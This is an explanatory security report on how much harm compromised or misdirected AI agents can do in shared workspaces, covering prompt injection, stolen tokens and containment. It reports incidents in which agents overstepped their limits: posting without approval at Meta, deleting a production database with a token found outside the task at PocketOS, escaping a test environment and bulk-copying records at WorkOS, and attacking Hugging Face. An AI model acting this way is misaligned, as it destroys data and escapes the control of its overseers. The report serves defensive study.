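# How much damage a compromised AI agent can do in a shared workspace, and how to contain it

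## What is a compromised agent, and what does "blast radius" measure?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as read files, send mail and change records. Organisations now give agents access to their shared workspace, meaning the mail, files, chat, customer records, tickets and code that many people and agents read and write. A misdirected agent is one that acts against its organisation's interests, whether because of an attack or an error. A compromised agent is a misdirected agent whose instructions, memory, tools or credentials have been influenced or taken over by an outsider. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm that one compromised component can cause before something independent of it stops the harm.

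### How an agent acts

A support agent might have to answer a customer's complaint about a late refund. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, calls the software around the model the "harness". The harness assembles a text containing the organisation's standing instructions, the employee's request, the complaint and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads this and writes more text, including a tool call, such as a request to look up the customer's order. The harness passes the call to the order system with a credential, often a token, which lets its holder use a service without logging in again. If the token covers the lookup, the order system returns the record. The harness adds the record to the text, and the model reads the extended text and produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or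 the harness stops it.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, divides the same cycle into belief, intention, permission and action, with each action's result feeding the next round of belief. "Belief" here means little more than what the text in front of the model implies about the world. This division helps locate the weak point. The order system checks the token but not the reason for the call, and the model's reasons can come from anything in its text, including a complaint that a stranger wrote.

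### How an agent comes to be misdirected

In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to language models' lack of separation between instructions and data. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Developers largely eliminated SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command, by making databases keep commands and data separate. Labeling outside content as data and training models to give it less weight both help against prompt injection, but David C doubts that anyone will remove the weakness completely.

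EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email to an employee could make Copilot disclose internal data to an outsider, without any action by the employee. The exposed data potentially included everything Copilot could access, which Cybersecurity Dive listed as chat histories, OneDrive documents, SharePoint content and Teams conversations. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had finished the repair by the time Aim published on 11 June. Microsoft said that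 the flaw had not affected customers, and Aim knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them, so the case shows only what an attacker could have reached.

How often prompt injection works depends on the model and on how many attempts the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, of which 8,648, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did much better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results show progress, but zero successes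 in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of around 2 per cent, and an attacker who has an employee's email address can make more than the 15 attempts Gray Swan tested.

An outsider can also bypass the model by stealing the keys and tokens that an agent uses to identify itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that thieves can take these credentials when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Whoever holds an agent's token can use the access it carries, even if the model resists every prompt injection.

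An attacker can also compromise an agent through its tools or memory. A model chooses a tool partly by reading its description, so a misleading description can steer the choice, and an outsider who controls a tool also controls what it returns to the model. The Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in its workflow gains the agent's power to modify contracts and approve payments. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, a false entry can keep influencing its work, sometimes for other users, after the original message is gone.

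Some misdirected agents have no attacker behind them. OpenAI describes a hypothetical invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into a contract. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report of a real case, in which an assistant altered an Australian booking system to reserve gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

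These causes can be hard to tell apart from the application's side, because the log shows a valid identity making a call it has permission to make. The Directorate points out that such logs look legitimate and so delay detection. The underlying reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. An agent can use the same permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. Some differences may still be visible, such as a thief using a token from an unfamiliar network address. The cause also matters a good deal during cleanup, because halting the agent does not stop someone else who holds its token. But an organisation can start estimating the possible damage in advance without knowing which cause it will face.

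### The confused deputy

This pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named it and described an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

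No component had malfunctioned. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the customer was able to use the compiler's right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permissions and its user's, and no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, a customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

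*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, applies the idea to agents, which act with their users' privileges and may do so on an attacker's instructions. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare was misled through one field, the file name. An agent is more exposed because it takes in outside text from every message, page and record it reads. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose content it processes. The rule is attractive, but it limits an assistant's usefulness in a shared workspace, where much of its work is answering strangers with the help of internal records. The Directorate is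 stricter still and advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Newer models such as Opus 5 give some reason for less pessimism, because attacks on them succeed less often. That makes the worst case rarer, but it doesn't reduce the damage the worst case would do, and it doesn't affect the risk from stolen tokens.

Shi and colleagues argue that nobody can settle an agent's safety by inspecting it in advance. Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any given agent would ever take a forbidden action. Someone could then build an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and takes a forbidden action, such as deleting the system's files, if and only if that program halts. The checker's result for this agent would show whether the program halts. No general procedure can decide that for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

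The proof is valid, but it covers all possible agents taken together and does not rule out guarantees about a particular one. It also assumes that the deletion succeeds when the agent attempts it. If the agent's credential does not permit deletion, an attempt will fail, so nobody has to predict whether the agent will try.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

An organisation can therefore ask what an agent's surroundings would let it do, which is easier to answer than what it will do. OpenAI defines three terms. The reachable surface covers which data and systems the agent can get into, what it can do there and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is needed.

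A control must be enforced to reduce the effective blast radius. A mail server that refuses outside addresses does this, but a line in the agent's instructions forbidding email to outsiders does not, because a misdirected agent may disregard it. Having a harness is not enough either, since OpenAI notes that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. Controls described as independent also need scrutiny, because a second model that reads the same injected text before approving an action may go wrong together with the first.

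OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the agent's token opens 40,000 case files and an employee must approve every outgoing message. The reachable surface includes all the files and any address to which the agent can prepare a message. The approval step limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read sensitive files by the time the employee sees a draft. The contents of those files are then in the agent's working text. They may already have gone to the company that hosts the model, and they could leave through another action that needs no approval, such as a comment on a ticket that customers can see. OpenAI concludes that an organisation has to limit both the data an agent can read and the effects it can have outside. In this deployment, the maximum completed effect is at least a bulk read of 40,000 files and, if the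 agent can post ticket comments, their disclosure as well.

The scoring method of Shi and colleagues is consistent with this. They rate an action by how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects can spread, and take the highest of the three scores. Reading one secret file changes nothing in the system and may affect nothing else, so an average would understate its severity. Under their method, the confidentiality score alone keeps the rating high.

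### What sets the size of the damage

Those ratings don't include speed, which was central to one of the cases Shi and colleagues analyse. In December 2025, WeChat, Alipay and other services reportedly froze the accounts of many people using the Doubao AI Phone, a handset with a built-in agent. The agent had been tapping the screen faster than any person could, to buy tickets and flash-sale goods for its users, and this triggered the platforms' bot defences. Every tap was within the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues account for the episode by giving the agent's plan a lower trust rating, which works, but the rate of action seems important enough to rate separately.

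Four quantities determine the damage: what the agent can reach, how fast it acts, how long it runs until something stops it, and how much of what it does is irreversible. They interact. If the support agent with 40,000 files reads one a second and someone stops it after ten minutes, it has read 600. At twice the speed, or with twice the delay, it would have read 1,200. If its token had opened only the 200 cases of a single team, the agent would have read them all in under three and a half minutes, and stopping it at ten minutes would have protected none of them.

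The time to stop is the period from the first harmful action until no further harmful action can occur. It differs from the time needed to repair a flaw. Microsoft took five months to fix the EchoLeak flaw after its discovery, but an actual theft through it might have taken far less time.

Whether damage can be undone depends more on the kind of action than on the number of actions. Staff can usually restore an altered record if they have a good backup, but they cannot recall a document that has reached an outsider. The gym assistant could not reverse even a single removal from a waiting list. If the contents of the 600 case files stayed in the agent's working text, deleting that text and any logs of it may be most of the repair needed, but if they left the organisation, all 600 disclosures are permanent.

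## How far have misdirected agents' actions spread in recorded incidents?

Four incidents between August 2025 and October 2026 have enough public detail to trace what an agent, or the holder of its token, reached, how fast the harm happened and what staff could undo. The harm spread differently in each. At Meta, an employee caused it by following an agent's advice. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage. At WorkOS, an agent copied records in bulk, and at Salesloft, a thief used one supplier's tokens to enter the systems of many other organisations.

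### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and when an employee followed it, engineers gained access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

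The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, or over two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, but Meta is the only source for both claims. ITPro does not report how Meta noticed the exposure or what ended it.

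The agent needed no authority beyond its ability to post on the forum. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that it had needed only a person who trusted its output. A Meta spokesperson emphasised that the agent itself had made no technical changes, Futurism reported. That is true, but the employee, much like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, used valid permissions to follow instructions from a source that lacked them. An inventory of what the agent could reach would have included the forum and might well have left out the data that the incident exposed.

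If the agent had waited for approval, the engineer might have caught the error. It is hard to say how likely that would have been, since the engineer presumably asked the agent because the answer was not obvious.

### A single command at PocketOS

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The database held the live data those businesses relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The *Railway API* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has the same date for the incident.

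The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a Railway token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume, which held the production database and, according to Crane, the database's ordinary backups.

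Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours and that many readers blamed PocketOS's own set-up.

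Crane is the main source for what the agent did, and he was not a neutral witness. He blamed Railway and Cursor, had contacted lawyers, and wrote before he knew whether the data would be recovered. He also quoted a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model generates this kind of explanation afterwards from the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

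Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Neither disputes that a token PocketOS wanted for managing domains could delete its database, which determined how far the damage could spread.

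PocketOS recovered its data. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab wrote that all of the data was back. It presumably came from the offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters such as hardware failure. Other customers could not count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after a deletion through the same programming interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

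Railway has since made deletions through that interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). If this had applied on 24 April, the agent could still have reached the same data just as quickly, but Crane's alert ten minutes later would have come well in time to reverse the deletion.

### Bulk copying at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. In this incident, an outside security researcher's agent left its test environment while running a cybersecurity benchmark. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the first confirmed access to one of the company's internal tools was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent sent rapid requests and copied records in bulk.

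Sales and other customer-facing staff used the tool to look up accounts. It combined data from the company's customer records, support system and customer communications, so it gave the agent a single source for names, email addresses, phone numbers, account histories, product usage, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS found that the incident affected only sales and support data. Its description of the exposed information doesn't include a record count, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

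A tool that reads from several systems gives their combined contents to any person or agent that can use it. The agent in this incident came from outside, but if WorkOS had connected its own agent to the tool, a prompt injection could have given an attacker access to the same records.

WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection:

- The tool was reachable from the internet.
- It accepted a weak, predictable credential that WorkOS had intended for developers' local use.
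- It had no rate limit.
- Monitoring did not pick up the activity soon enough.

WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one. The company wrote that the controls it lacked would have prevented or mitigated the incident. Closing the tool to the internet or rejecting the weak credential would probably have kept the agent out. A rate limit would only have slowed the copying, which helps if somebody notices in time.

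An employee noticed unusually high usage of one of the connected systems on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended. WorkOS removed public access to the tool that day and replaced the credentials of connected services by the end of the next day.

WorkOS did not know at first whose agent it was. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, described the activity as part of a wider rise in attacks using AI agents. The researcher then came forward, and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher also said they had deleted the data without sharing it. This seems likely, since they came forward voluntarily, but WorkOS cites no independent check of the deletion.

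### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. According to The Record, customers typically connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. Each connection depended on a token. An intruder took the tokens and used them directly, without needing to mislead the chatbot's language model.

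The intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2025), then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The thefts from Salesforce began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large volumes of data and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August, the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

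News coverage often gives the number of victims as more than 700. Google gave that figure to The Hacker News (2025) as the number of "potentially impacted" organisations, but didn't include it in its own report. Salesforce said a small number of its customers were affected, and by early September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Some victims would have had no duty or wish to announce a loss, so 22 is surely too low. Cloudflare (2025), itself a victim, said hundreds of organisations were affected, which seems the safest description.

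Cloudflare also published the most detailed timeline. The intruder entered the company's Salesforce system on 12 August, took some case data the next day and spent much of 14 August studying how the system worked. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, using Salesforce's standard bulk export function, so the speed did not depend on AI. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August from Salesforce and Salesloft, who had already revoked the tokens.

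The intruder did not get attachments but did get the text of support cases, which can include anything a customer pasted in. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own tokens and replaced them. It saw no suspicious activity involving them. Each token could have let the intruder move from Salesloft through Cloudflare to one of Cloudflare's customers, even if that customer did not know about Drift.

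### The incidents compared

| | Meta | PocketOS | WorkOS | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Wrong advice, posted without approval | Agent's attempt to fix a credential mismatch | Researcher's agent left its test environment | Outsider stole tokens |
| **Authority used** | Permissions of the employee who followed the advice | Token with access to the whole account | Weak credential meant for developers | Customers' tokens for Drift |
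| **What it reached** | Sensitive company and user data | Production database and ordinary backups | Sales, support and chat records | Salesforce data of probably hundreds of organisations, and a few mailboxes |
| **Speed** | About two hours of exposure | Nine seconds | Bulk copying within a day | Just over three minutes for the main theft at Cloudflare |
| **How staff noticed** | Unclear | Founder raised the alarm within ten minutes | Employee saw high usage after the copying | Suppliers told Cloudflare six days after the main theft |
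| **What stopped it** | Unclear | Nothing; the deletion finished | Nothing before the bulk copying ended | Suppliers revoked the tokens |
| **Recovery** | No known misuse | All data, within about three days | Researcher reported deleting the copies | New tokens; no way to recall the copied data |
| **How harm spread** | Through a person | In one action | By volume | Across organisations |

At PocketOS, WorkOS and Cloudflare, no one noticed the deletion or the main copying until it was over. Staff would have had to react within seconds at PocketOS and within about three minutes at Cloudflare to interrupt it. But the intruder had been inside Cloudflare's Salesforce system for more than four days before the main theft, and the researcher's agent first entered the WorkOS tool five days before the bulk copying. An alarm at the first unusual login could have prevented most of the loss at both companies.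 PocketOS had no such warning period, and a limit on the number of commands would not have helped either, because the agent sent only one destructive command.

Unlike in the other incidents, tighter permissions for the agent would have changed little at Meta. The company would have needed a check on the employee's change, whoever had suggested it. In Cloudflare's case, the tokens had leaked from the systems of a supplier, Salesloft, which knew about the theft first. How quickly Cloudflare could stop the incident therefore depended partly on how quickly Salesloft acted.

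Each of these incidents involved at most one agent. But about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI did not know about it for roughly a week, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Limits of the incident record

The four incidents show that agents and their tokens can cause these kinds of harm, and how quickly, but not how often it happens. Cyera, a data-security company, has made one of the larger attempts to count such cases. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 cases relevant to businesses. By their count, an AI system caused harm without any outside attacker in 188 of these.

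The figure of 188 is less exact than it looks. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the records with an AI model and then reviewed the results by hand. They define the 188 once as cases without an attacker and once as cases involving corporate production systems, which may not be the same cases. Their three categories of harm add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The collection also includes robotaxis that stranded passengers and complaints that individual users posted about coding tools, so it extends well beyond agents in shared workspaces. They also wrote that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, although Railway had recovered the data a month earlier.

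That is not the only such error. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss". For the Meta case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) relies on one article from The Verge, which credits The Information. Several databases may therefore list an incident without adding any independent evidence that it happened as described.

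Reporting also favours dramatic cases. An owner notices at once when a database is deleted in nine seconds, but an agent that reads files it should not have read may leave no sign. Halamish and Tokarev counted 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code and only 22 of exposed data or secrets, but they suspect that many organisations never discover exposures or never disclose them. The counts therefore don't show that agents delete data three times as often as they leak it. Successful containment is also rarely reported, such as when an agent tries to delete a database but lacks the permission.

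Even destructive incidents can go almost unnoticed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a database and the disk holding its data. Nobody replied in the thread. The report may be mistaken, but it closely resembles the PocketOS incident, and the main visible difference is that Crane had an audience.

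Surveys suggest that incidents are far more common than the public record implies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that two thirds of organisations had an agent-related security incident in the past year, citing research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security. However, respondents reported their own incidents and may have counted anything from a brief disruption to a serious data leak. Token Security and Cyera also have an interest in high numbers because they sell security products, though that alone does not make the numbers wrong.

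The most serious gap is that nobody has a reliable count of the agents in use or the tasks they carry out. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If incidents rose tenfold while companies ran ten times as many agents, the risk per agent would not have changed, and if companies ran twenty times as many, it would have halved.

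## What do ransomware and insider-threat records tell us about agents?

Investigators have studied far more ransomware and insider incidents than AI agent incidents, and for much longer. An insider starts with valid access to the organisation's systems, and ransomware can act faster than people can respond. A misdirected agent shares both traits. The older records may therefore help to estimate speed, reach and cost where there are few records of agent incidents, but only for figures that depend on these shared traits.

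### How a ransomware intrusion unfolds

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. An attack usually has four stages. The attackers first get in, for example through a software flaw, a stolen password or an attachment that an employee opens. They then move from the first machine to others, which security engineers call lateral movement, and collect administrators' logins as they go. Next, they copy data so that they can threaten to publish it. Finally, they encrypt the files, which is when many victims first notice the attack.

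The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), went through all four. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the service's board, the attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. The intruder first compromised the HSE's servers on 7 May, 50 days later. By 12 May the intruder had also compromised systems in seven hospitals, and the encryption began at 1 a.m. on 14 May. HSE managers told PwC that the encryption affected 80 per cent of the service's IT environment.

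PwC gave two main reasons for this reach. The national health network was "flat", with few internal barriers, so an intruder in one part could get to most others. Administrators' permissions across the network were also complex, and nobody had mapped them. Some hospitals ran their own networks but had linked them to the HSE's so that a user logged in to one could use the other without logging in again. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that these links helped the intruder enter the networks of Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health.

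Both of those bodies prevented widespread encryption. The Department's monitoring company raised an alert on 13 May, two days after the intruder got in, and the Department deployed a security tool the same day. Beaumont reported malicious activity to the HSE on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed it about unhandled threats on 13 May, but the HSE did not open an investigation. All three organisations had some notice, and their outcomes differed largely because of how they responded.

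The HSE eventually responded by shutting down its whole network, which cut off systems that the ransomware had not touched. Some hospitals whose own systems still worked lost access to national ones, and 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. If an organisation can only stop an intrusion by switching everything off, the resulting disruption adds to the damage.

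The attacker released a decryption key within a week, without payment, but the HSE did not finish decrypting all its servers until 21 September. PwC thought it highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key. The Comptroller and Auditor General put the HSE's costs in 2021 at €37 million in running expenses and €14 million in capital spending. These figures exclude the independently run hospitals and much of the staff time.

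### NotPetya at Maersk

The HSE's intruder moved between systems by hand. PwC counted this as a mitigating factor, because ransomware that spread by itself could have done more harm. NotPetya, which hit the shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017, did spread by itself. Maersk handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. Fortune's *Shipping Giant Maersk Suffering Global Outage After Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), a Reuters story from that day, reports that the company confirmed outages across the world.

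Maersk's technology chief later told Computer Weekly that NotPetya had infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, at which point it "basically ran out of things to infect". That is an average of nearly 150 machines a second. The same article also puts the number of servers at 6,200, which barely changes the average. NotPetya destroyed about 3,500 of those servers and made all 1,200 of the company's applications inaccessible.

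Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days after the NotPetya attack. SecurityWeek reported that employees meanwhile handled 80 per cent of the usual volume of work by hand. The attack cost at least $250 million, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*.

No security team could have assessed an alert, agreed on a response and carried it out in time to save most of those machines. Only barriers already in place could have saved them, and whether such barriers work in practice is a question for studies of segmentation. At the HSE, by contrast, a team that acted on the warnings of 12 and 13 May might still have prevented the encryption.

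### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's entry and their first lateral movement to another system. Announcing its *Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) gave an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and called this a 65 per cent increase in speed on 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the attacker began extracting data within four minutes of entry.

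CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026), published in August, describes a newer case in which a criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group specialised in cloud applications that employees open with a single shared login. This case is closer to an agent in a shared workspace than most ransomware is, because the group could reach the data through a valid account without breaking into one machine after another.

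Some intruders now use their own AI agents. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warned about an open-source tool that its developer intended for authorised security testing. A person describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents driven by a language model carry out most of the intrusion. Some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. In one case, compromising a cloud backup service's customers opened the way to more than 2,250 further customer environments.

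The FBI's three hours cover more of the attack than the 29 minutes do, because they start before entry and end at a later and harder step. The FBI also wrote that the tool produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms, although its speed leaves defenders little time to act on them. The FBI recorded attempts at lateral movement that security software on the victims' machines blocked, and speed did not help the tool there because the software stopped the action itself.

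Intruders often stay hidden for much longer than they need to spread. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false identities. The IT workers are especially relevant here because their employers give them their access.

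Much of the rise to 14 days came from a larger number of those long cases, so it does not show that companies became slower at noticing ordinary crime. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median was about nine days when organisations detected the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

The 22 seconds in that title is the time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to another. The median was more than eight hours in 2022. The second group may still take longer to start work after the hand-off. In one case Mandiant investigated, the second group's earliest hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection, which would have given a prepared team enough time to isolate a single machine.

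CrowdStrike and Mandiant draw on their own cases, so their figures do not describe intrusions in general. But 14 days is nearly 700 times as long as 29 minutes, a gap too large for differences in sampling to explain. An organisation that cut its detection time from two weeks to one day would still usually be too late to prevent lateral movement.

### Three kinds of insider incident

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of insider incident. A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness or a mistake. A malicious insider knowingly misuses access. In the third kind, an outsider steals an employee's credentials and acts under that employee's name, so the system treats the thief as an insider.

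The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) is the best-known attempt to price them. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one material insider incident. It estimated an average annual cost of $19.5 million per organisation, made up as follows:

| Kind of incident | Average number a year | Average cost of each | Annual cost |
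|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The amounts are less precise than they look. The averages add up to about 25 incidents per organisation, but the 7,490 incidents that Ponemon says it analysed work out to about 21 each. Every participant had suffered an incident, so $19.5 million is not the expected loss for an average organisation. The total also includes the cost of ongoing monitoring and of technology such as software licences. DTEX, which sponsored the study, sells products for managing insider risk, so it has an interest in high figures, though Ponemon conducted the interviews.

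Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in the previous study, and contained only 13 per cent of incidents within 30 days. Stopping the harmful activity itself probably took much less time, since few employers would knowingly let an employee go on stealing data for two months. Annual costs averaged $14.2 million where containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million where it took more than 90. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) concludes that faster containment lowers the cost. That is plausible, but serious incidents also take longer to contain, so some of the difference would remain even if everyone worked faster.

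The telecommunications company Verizon compiles breach records from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Insiders took part in 12 per cent of them, down from 18 per cent a year earlier. Errors accounted for nearly 9 per cent of breaches and deliberate misuse of access for just under 4 per cent.

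Even the deliberate misuse was mostly not malicious in the usual sense. Convenience was a motive in 60 per cent of those breaches, for example when employees emailed company data to a personal account so they could work from home. Financial gain was a motive in 33 per cent. Verizon's analysts say a malicious employee's blast radius can occasionally match or exceed that of an outside attack, but they do not measure it.

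Verizon classes a thief with an employee's password as an external actor, while Ponemon counts the same thief as an insider. Verizon also uses "breach" only for a confirmed disclosure of data, so the deletion at PocketOS would not qualify. Ransomware featured in 48 per cent of Verizon's breaches but only 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, and both figures can be right because the cases come from different sources.

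### How far the comparison holds

An agent combines features of both kinds of threat and has some that neither shares:

| Feature | Insider | Ransomware | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Valid from the start | Intruders must obtain it | Valid from the start |
| **Speed** | Usually a person's working pace | Minutes to days for intruders; seconds per machine if self-spreading | As fast as its tools respond |
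| **Main limit on reach** | The person's permissions | Network barriers and the logins intruders obtain | Its tokens' permissions, and what people do on its advice |
| **What directs it** | The person's aims, habits and mistakes | The attackers' plan, or fixed code | Its task, plus any text it reads |
| **Motive to profile** | Sometimes, such as money or a grudge | Usually money | None |
| **Shared weakness** | Limited, because people differ | Strong, where machines have the same flaw | Strong, where copies use the same model and settings |
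| **Early warning** | Sometimes, such as a resignation or earlier violations | Often, during the stages before encryption | Possibly none |

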